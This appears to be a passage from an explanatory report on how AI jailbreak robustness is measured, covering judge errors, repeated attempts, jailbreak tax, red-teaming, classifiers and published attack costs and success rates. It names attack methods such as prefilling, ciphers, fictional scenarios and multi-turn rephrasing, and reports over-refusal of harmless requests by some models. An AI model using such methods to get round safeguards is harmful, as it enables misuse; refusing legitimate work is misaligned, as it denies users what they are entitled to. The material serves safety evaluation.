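| Automated search for text to append | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search for a prompt | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
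| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from, was the best of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the worst according to the rubric. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection step had picked. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation to be the task. This helps explain why the two methods disagreed, since such an answer contains no refusal phrase but gives no help with the request.

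The attack also used four languages, and keyword matching counted a success if any of the four answers lacked a refusal phrase. Answers that are neither refusals nor help may be common outside English. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers from a Llama model in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 94 of 311 Swahili answers "invalid", compared with none in English. A judge limited to "refused" and "complied" would misclassify these answers.

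The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, where the rubric-based judge found 56 out of 150, so it was not simply a compromise between the other two methods. Nobody had checked the rubric-based judge against independent labels for these answers, and two of the attacks used the same model as the judge to write or select prompts. The judge's 2.7% is more plausible than 96.0%, but it may not be the true rate.

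Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many tries each attack got. In the main test on Vicuna, the fictional scenario got one answer per request, while rewording by the target model got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. By the rubric, the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests and rewording on 64%. When the researchers allowed five answers for the fictional scenario and a single search of up to five rounds for rewording, the ranking reversed, with 66% for the fictional scenario and 16% for rewording. Rewording lost starting points as well as tries, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. The researchers ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance. Still, either comparison alone would have made the ranking look more secure than it was.

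### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A 2% chance of success per attempt becomes about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar without using any jailbreak. In their main test, Llama 2 gave no harmful help on any of the 50 plain requests, according to all three judges. They then asked for 100 answers to each request. The measured success rate rose to 100% of requests with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the rubric. One researcher read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, though by a subjective standard.

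The formula stops being accurate when attempts are not independent or requests differ in difficulty. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models both effects, since some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others and retries of one wording share the same odds. If ten out of 100 requests have a 20% chance per attempt and the other 90 never work, the average chance is 2%, as before. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on the ten vulnerable requests and no others, so the attack success rate is about 10% instead of 87%. Whenever requests differ in this way, using the average in the formula overestimates the success rate. Attackers who learn from their failures may still do better than the formula predicts.

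How random the model's answers are also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled two Llama 2 models at different temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. This left the average much the same and helped an attacker with many tries.

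Allowing more attempts also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one false success in 50 attempts about 39.5% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that makes up to 10,000 random changes to each prompt. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore have a person check the apparent successes, or at least require more than one per request before counting the refusal as failed.

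### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A judge that recognises real help may still fail to measure how good it is. Souly and colleagues suspected in 2024 that jailbreaks made models less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so if a jailbreak made its answers worse, it must have reduced the model's ability. They also put harmless exam questions inside the same jailbreaks and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

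Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss in 2025 and called it the jailbreak tax. Because it is hard to check whether an answer about weapons is right, they used maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions through instructions or further training, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is

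(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% thus has a tax of 50%. The highest tax was 92%, for an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt. Filling the prompt with examples reduced accuracy very little. How often an attack overcame refusals was not clearly linked to how much it reduced accuracy. The tax was no lower for larger models, even at 405 billion parameters. These results gave developers some reason to hope that a jailbreak would usually spoil the answer.

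That hope has faded. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, either for its bug bounty or as government testers, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. The Anthropic researchers used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. For each combination of jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

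When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that defeat weaker ones. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under an automated attack that searches for text to get past the classifiers. This attack got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three models that had them. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer worked against the classifiers, so an attacker could not have used them to get these good answers from the product.

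Averaged over all the models, the loss was still larger on the set that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Serious attacks take many steps, so this result may be more relevant than the multiple-choice scores, but it comes from one task and only some of the jailbreaks.

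The two studies' main findings conflict less than they seem to. None of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested needed another model to write it, so the study left out the type of attack that had the highest tax in 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. But an attacker can choose a jailbreak with a low tax, and the earlier study found some of those too. As Zhu and colleagues recommend, developers of strong models should assume that a jailbroken answer may be nearly as good as a normal one. Testers should read the answers before dismissing a jailbreak as empty.

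### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear violation of the first condition in a well-known 2023 paper, which reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper chose the highest-scoring of 392 answers to each request for its own attack, but used a single answer for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests from another study to Llama 2 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88%, with a similar but not identical judge. A new attack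 should therefore have to beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

Even with equal tries, a judge can make more mistakes on one system than on another. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly reports as successes, the expected result is

reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has *t* = 76% and *f* = 16% on the first system, it reports a rate of 46%. If it has *t* = 90% and *f* = 30% on the second, it reports 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

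This can happen in a before-and-after test as well. A fix might teach a model to decline with a long, friendly explanation instead of a short apology, and a judge that mistakes the explanation for help would report that the fix had failed. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each version and estimate *t* and *f* separately. Solving the equation for the true rate then gives

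*a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

which returns 50% for both systems in the example. The correction becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together, as they would be for a judge that does little better than guessing.

The requests have to be comparable too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of 160 "harmful" requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering the set's ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and arguably break it in the other seven. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

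Better judges remove only some of these differences. When Bin Safi left out the three small judges that missed most compliance, the highest compliance rate among the remaining judges was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. With one judge, later decisions about how to apply the rubric raised the share of answers not counted as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share counted as compliance barely changed. Reports should therefore give both shares, the exact judge and the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues would add a curve showing success against the number of attempts, so readers could compare two systems at the same number of attempts.

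Most published rates don't come with all this information, so a difference of ten or twenty points between two studies may reflect only how the researchers measured. A tester who only wants to show that a system can be broken needs just one harmful answer that a competent person has checked.

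## How do developers test their own models before and after release?

Before release, AI developers use staff and automated attackers to try to get past a new model's refusals, a practice known as red-teaming. They also give early access to government bodies and private firms that do the same. They fix the weaknesses these testers find, then test again. After release, they monitor live use for attacks and pay outsiders who report new jailbreaks. When they find a new technique, they retrain a classifier or the model to stop it, then check that old attacks still fail and that harmless requests still get an answer.

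SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one round of pre-release testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. It tested several configurations, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With the classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated configurations a week later, and the new version refused all of the requests with the classifiers off.

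The configurations with production safeguards refused every request throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. But the retest used the same benchmark that exposed the fault, so the jump from 2.1% to 100% can't show whether the model now refuses this kind of request in general or has only learned to recognise one task.

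The weakness extended beyond one benchmark. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both new models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, which is the main reason to repeat old tests on every release.

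### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Developers do much of their internal testing with automated attackers, which can make far more attempts than people can. Anthropic had one try to get Claude Fable 5 to complete a short task related to offensive cybersecurity. The attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. One of those models, Opus 4.6, had no classifiers to block cyber requests, so part of the difference between it and Fable 5 comes from adding classifiers at all. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

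The same launch announcement also reports that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on four cyber benchmarks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so the result shows how broadly the classifiers block cyber requests made openly but provides no evidence about jailbreaks.

OpenAI gave the four private teams that tested GPT-6 Astra a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. They rated each jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and then by how much it reduced the model's ability, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. They also gave OpenAI complete records of their attacks so that it could reproduce them and fix the weaknesses they exposed. Several of these firms had worked on earlier launches and already knew OpenAI's policies. This makes them stronger attackers than newcomers, but they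 may also keep returning to familiar methods.

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window". That progress is more informative than the total number of hours, because a skilled team that makes progress in a short test might well succeed in a longer one.

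In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who find and report flaws. These outsiders may use methods that the developer's staff haven't thought of, and the bounty can run for as long as the product is on sale. By launch, Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Hours are a crude measure of effort, because ten experts working for 100 hours each test a model more seriously than 1,000 beginners working for one hour each. Developers also learn only about the flaws people choose to report, and someone who can earn more by using or selling a jailbreak has little reason to submit it.

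### Rapid response

After release, developers can study real attacks on their models. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of Fable 5 traffic for this purpose, which it says harms its relations with customers. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme and says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. It also tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators have found and want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen.

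Developers may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, which is too few to train a classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution and introduced the first benchmark for it. A language model writes many jailbreaks similar to the observed one, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers called this step proliferation. The developer then trains a defence on the generated examples and tests it on unseen attacks.

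Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which used proliferation. The best one retrained a classifier that checks the user's input. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and of less similar attacks by more than 15. An attack that worked on 60% of requests before retraining would therefore work on less than 0.25% afterwards if it was similar to the example, and on less than 4% if it was less similar. The benefit also depended on the number and quality of the examples the language model generated.

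The experiment used models that are now outdated, so its percentages don't describe current products. The difference between the two factors probably still matters, because it corresponds to the difference between a replay test and a variant test. A response trained on one attack protects best against that attack, and Anthropic's classifier for the technique Amazon reported is a recent example of such a response.

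### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a written list of rules, or constitution, whereas rapid response starts from an attack that someone has already found. The rules describe what users may and may not ask for. Language models use them to generate large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, including disguised and translated ones, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. To change what the classifiers block, the company edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

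Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype, but none found a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, so the researchers built a second version. On synthetic tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

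The bounty result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. When Anthropic put a version of the improved classifiers online for a public challenge in February 2025, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. The attackers needed many hours, so the classifiers still offered some protection. But combining one configuration's robustness result with another's usability result can be misleading.

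*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, introduced the next generation of classifiers in early 2026. These classifiers evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to write exchanges in which the answer looked innocent on its own. A classifier that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also reads the model's internal activity, which adds very little computation because the model produces this activity anyway. With these changes, the system used one-fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' own baseline, which ran a full classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak.

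Fable 5's classifiers extend this work, but Anthropic gave up much of the precision for broader coverage. The launch figure of up to 5% counts sessions with a fallback, and a session contains many requests, so dividing it by 0.05% doesn't show how much stricter the system became. Still, the low refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported clearly doesn't describe Fable 5 users' experience.

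### What developers report about jailbreak tests

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or model card when they release a model. These documents differ too much for readers to rank the companies by them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra show how much the documents differ.

| Model tested | Attacks | Safeguards in place | Reported result |
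|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Outside red teams, bug bounty | Model and classifiers | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Fixed set of adversarial prompts | Refusal training only | 91.5% to 98.3% refused, depending on the subject |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Known jailbreaks, variants, searches for new ones | Model and production safeguards | Old attacks failed; new ones worked until OpenAI added mitigations |
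| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Internal set of single-message jailbreak templates | Underlying model | Almost all harmful requests refused in chat |

xAI counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets an answer to a request that the model would previously have refused. This is good practice, but single-message templates are among the easiest attacks to withstand. They leave out attackers who adapt over a conversation, and they leave out fresh search. FAR.AI's search later found a cheap universal jailbreak for the newer Grok 4.5. The two results concern different versions and different attacks, and both could be accurate. A reader who relied on the first would still have been surprised by the second.

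Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a predecessor of Gemini 4, doesn't fit into the table because it lists results from automated evaluations, not red-teaming, and gives each one as a change from an earlier model. A five-point improvement could mean the share of safe answers rose from 50% to 55% or from 94% to 99%. Google also attacks its own models and adds filters outside them, as its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes, but a change score is little help in judging how well these defences work.

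OpenAI publishes the most detailed numbers. It later ran the fixed adversarial prompts on two cheaper models in the GPT-6 family, again without production safeguards:

| Share of prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

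The large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors partly reflects how OpenAI made the test. The prompts targeted earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better. Taking half the prompts from a held-out attacker doesn't remove this bias. The tests with adaptive attackers are fairer to the older models because those attackers adjust to whichever model they face, and the GPT-6 models did better on those tests too.

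GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models, yet it refused more of the cyber prompts than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones. SecureBio measured refusals of both harmful and harmless biology requests for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

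### Testing again after an update

OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks when it updates a model, and the results don't always improve. For its December 2025 GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI tested the model on harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks, leaving out examples that all its models already handled safely. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering did better than its predecessor, but the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the automated judge that graded the responses. The decline would have looked smaller if the test had included the easy examples.

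Developers can update models within weeks of release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, covers new versions of models released in July. ChatGPT got the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding product Codex kept the July one, so OpenAI had to distinguish them by month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, about two weeks after those models first appeared, and includes a section on jailbreaks. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, both updated models resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attackers had.

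The same article shows why scores from different cards are hard to compare. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol 0.954 for safe responses to severe biology prompts and 0.945 for dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. In September, OpenAI had reported 0.943 and 0.911 for what appears to be the same evaluation of the same model. OpenAI warns that its test sets and judges change over time, and that comparison figures may come from later versions of the older model. Either could explain the difference. The dual-use scores differ by 3.4 points, more than the 2.6-point improvement that the October figures show for GPT-6 Sol. Comparing the old model's September score with the new model's October score would more than double the apparent improvement.

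In all these cases, OpenAI had changed the model, but an unchanged system needs retesting too. OpenAI says it keeps testing after release. A card published on launch day can't include those results, though OpenAI could add them later. It revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026, for example to correct health scores and clarify its alignment tests, but none of the changes it logged that month added new jailbreak results for Astra itself.

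### Loosening safeguards after release

Developers also relax their safeguards, usually because too many harmless requests get blocked. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked to release the model sooner, and expected to narrow the block later. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests that fell back to Opus 5 dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

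Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the block rate before or after the change, the number of harmful requests tested, or any jailbreak test results.

The 85% figure can't fill this gap. Suppose the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests a day, ten of them from people trying to build a weapon, and the new one stops 150. Those 150 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. Almost everything the classifier blocked was harmless, so the number of fallbacks would be about the same either way.

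Developers also have a specific reason to retest jailbreaks after a change like this. In the same announcement, Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such requests are likely to fall into the safety margin, which the update narrowed. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. If so, it could let through more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. This is plausible because the rules and the training data both improved, but only a test with disguised requests could confirm it.

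Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The lack of a known critical-severity jailbreak is some evidence that the safeguards still hold. But the Fable 5 launch used a different standard, "no universal jailbreak", so comparing the two results can't show whether resistance rose or fell.

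The two improvements in false positives are not measured on the same scale, because Anthropic used the term differently in each case. For Fable 5.1, it counts only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". It also chose a wide safety margin for this model because of its stronger cyber skills. Blocks inside the margin are deliberate, so they don't count as false positives, and widening the margin could reduce the number of false positives without any more users getting answers. In the August announcement about biology, however, Anthropic described very low-risk requests within the margin as false positives.

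SecureBio's pair of figures for GPT-6 Astra suggests a simple remedy. Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same private set of harmful, disguised and harmless requests, then publish the share that each one blocked without revealing the requests. Readers could then see how much protection was lost in exchange for the extra access.

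## How do outside researchers test deployed models, and why do their results differ?

Outside researchers can attack several companies' models in the same way and compare the results, while system cards mostly compare a new model with the same company's earlier ones. The researchers usually work through the same interface as paying customers, so they often can't tell which safeguard stopped an attack. The tests they published in 2026 use different measures, including dollar costs, success rates and composite scores, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

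### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taking most from papers, code repositories and online communities and developing a few themselves. Some blocks contain the harmful request, while others add a persona, disguise the text or ask for more detail afterwards. The blocks form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

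The researchers tested the combinations on four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To count as universal in a domain, a combination had to work on at least four of eight requests, then half of 24 new ones, and finally three quarters of the domain's full set of 72. A combination that worked on 75% of requests would pass the first round about 97% of the time, so that round saved money while screening out few combinations that would have qualified.

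| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |

The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain tested. The report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

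FAR.AI got the $58 average by dividing its spending on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,650, compared with about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's average is higher mostly because the test found fewer jailbreaks, but also because the test cost more.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but wants to know that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates one at a time, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that qualifies. The expected cost is roughly

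price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

If an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate jailbreak in 50 is universal, and testing each candidate takes 20 attempts on average, the attacker should expect to pay $50. (These figures are invented.) The cost model gives a higher figure if the working jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because a random search is less likely to find one when they are clustered together than when the same number are scattered through the pool.

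The estimated cost of cyber attacks on Grok 4.5 varies about fortyfold depending on the definition used. The launch statement gives $24, which appears to be an average like the $58. The one-at-a-time attacker would pay $206, and one who skipped the quick screen would pay $954. But under every setting the researchers tried, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two models were the hardest.

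The dollar figures are therefore more useful for ranking systems than for estimating what an attack would cost. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the attacker's labour and any accounts lost to bans. They also depend on what the developer charges, so if a company doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would appear twice as hard to break.

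The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen candidates works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 of the whole pool would. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, and FAR.AI converts that number into a dollar cost. The bound is the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so readers can't use it to tell which of these models is best defended. It also applies only to an attacker who searches this pool at random.

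The judge's errors affect the counts too. An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks, all using GPT-5.4-mini, found that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, the judge marked 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology it missed 33%. If it missed a third of successes under every attack, a biology jailbreak that worked on all requests would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten expert combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the high miss rate weakens the evidence from finding no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

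Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't change the comparison between models because the error rates were similar, but they could check this only for Grok and Gemini. The labelled sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, but after review none was a real jailbreak, so the sample couldn't show how often the judge missed successful jailbreaks of those models. (Labellers had first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, but reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts reversed all five.) Still, judge errors alone seem unlikely to have turned hundreds of universal jailbreaks into none.

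FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with the weapons or cyber attacks covered. FAR.AI says several companies already run the necessary defences, such as filtering requests and answers and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

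A system that falls short of the standard lacks protection that competitors have. Meeting the standard is less informative, because it shows only that the system resisted a fixed list of techniques. The test's threshold for a universal jailbreak also excludes an attack that works on 70% of a domain's requests, so a system could be vulnerable to many such attacks and still have no universal jailbreak.

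### Success rates for prompts, conversations and a single attack

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-prompt attacks on AI models with attacks made over a conversation (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). The researchers sent 2,006 adversarial prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also made about 466 attempts per model in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies, for example by rephrasing a refused request, adopting a persona or splitting the task into parts. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

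| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

These models have since been replaced, but their rankings show that a single-prompt score can be a poor guide to how a model handles a persistent attacker. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models for conversations. Results also depended on settings, as turning on reasoning halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations.

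GPT-5.4's ninefold increase can't be attributed entirely to the conversations, though, because the two tests used different attacks and seem to have covered different topics. An attacker in a conversation can always open with a prompt that works on its own, so on the same requests, extra turns shouldn't make a model safer. Yet attack success rates for all three Nova models were at least 26 points lower in conversations. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in strength for at least some models, which may also explain part of GPT-5.4's increase.

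The conversation figures are also less precise than they look, because the confidence intervals treat every attempt as independent. Each conversation contained about five attempts, which probably tended to succeed or fail together. The study takes its success labels from Cisco's earlier evaluation work and doesn't report how well they agree with human judgement.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt succeeds against current models. Its attacks include single prompts and conversations. Gray Swan is also a security company, and it keeps its test items private.

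| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A model's average compliance rate across many attacks can be low even if one attack almost always works. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for FAR.AI. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. They then tried prefilling, a known class of attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. When they used the same short text every time, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

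The "up to" figure of 99.4% is the highest result, not an average. Even so, an attacker with this text would not need the kind of search FAR.AI priced in July. The attack requires writing the start of the model's answer. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can do that, but a company that hosts a model can refuse such input or filter the output.

A result like this can be expressed as a resilience gap, a measure defined in October 2025 in the *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The gap is the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same judges for both. For Kimi K3.1 Pro under prefilling, it would be about 99 percentage points at worst. The gap can be interpreted only alongside the refusal rate without an attack, because a model that complies with harmful requests when asked plainly would have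 a gap close to zero. For example, Gemini 3 Pro would have had a tiny gap on the requests for extremist persuasion that it almost never refused.

### Combining refusals with harmless answers

Unlike the measures described so far, Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, takes over-refusal into account. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the first.

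A single score is convenient for someone comparing dozens of models, but very different systems can get the same score. In an invented example, refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. One system refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 84% and answers 88%. Both score 85.3, although the second gives harmful help eight times as often. A hospital might find the first system unusable, while a school might prefer it.

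The index's average score can also hide weak resistance to jailbreaks, because most of its evaluations were not designed to test for it. The adversarial evaluation's separate score is a better measure of whether refusals hold under attack.

The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or offensive hacking, and omits areas where the right answer depends on judgement or context, such as bias and privacy. This makes it easier to decide what the model should have done, but the results provide little information about refusals in the omitted areas. Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, so the choice of harms was not fully independent of the industry.

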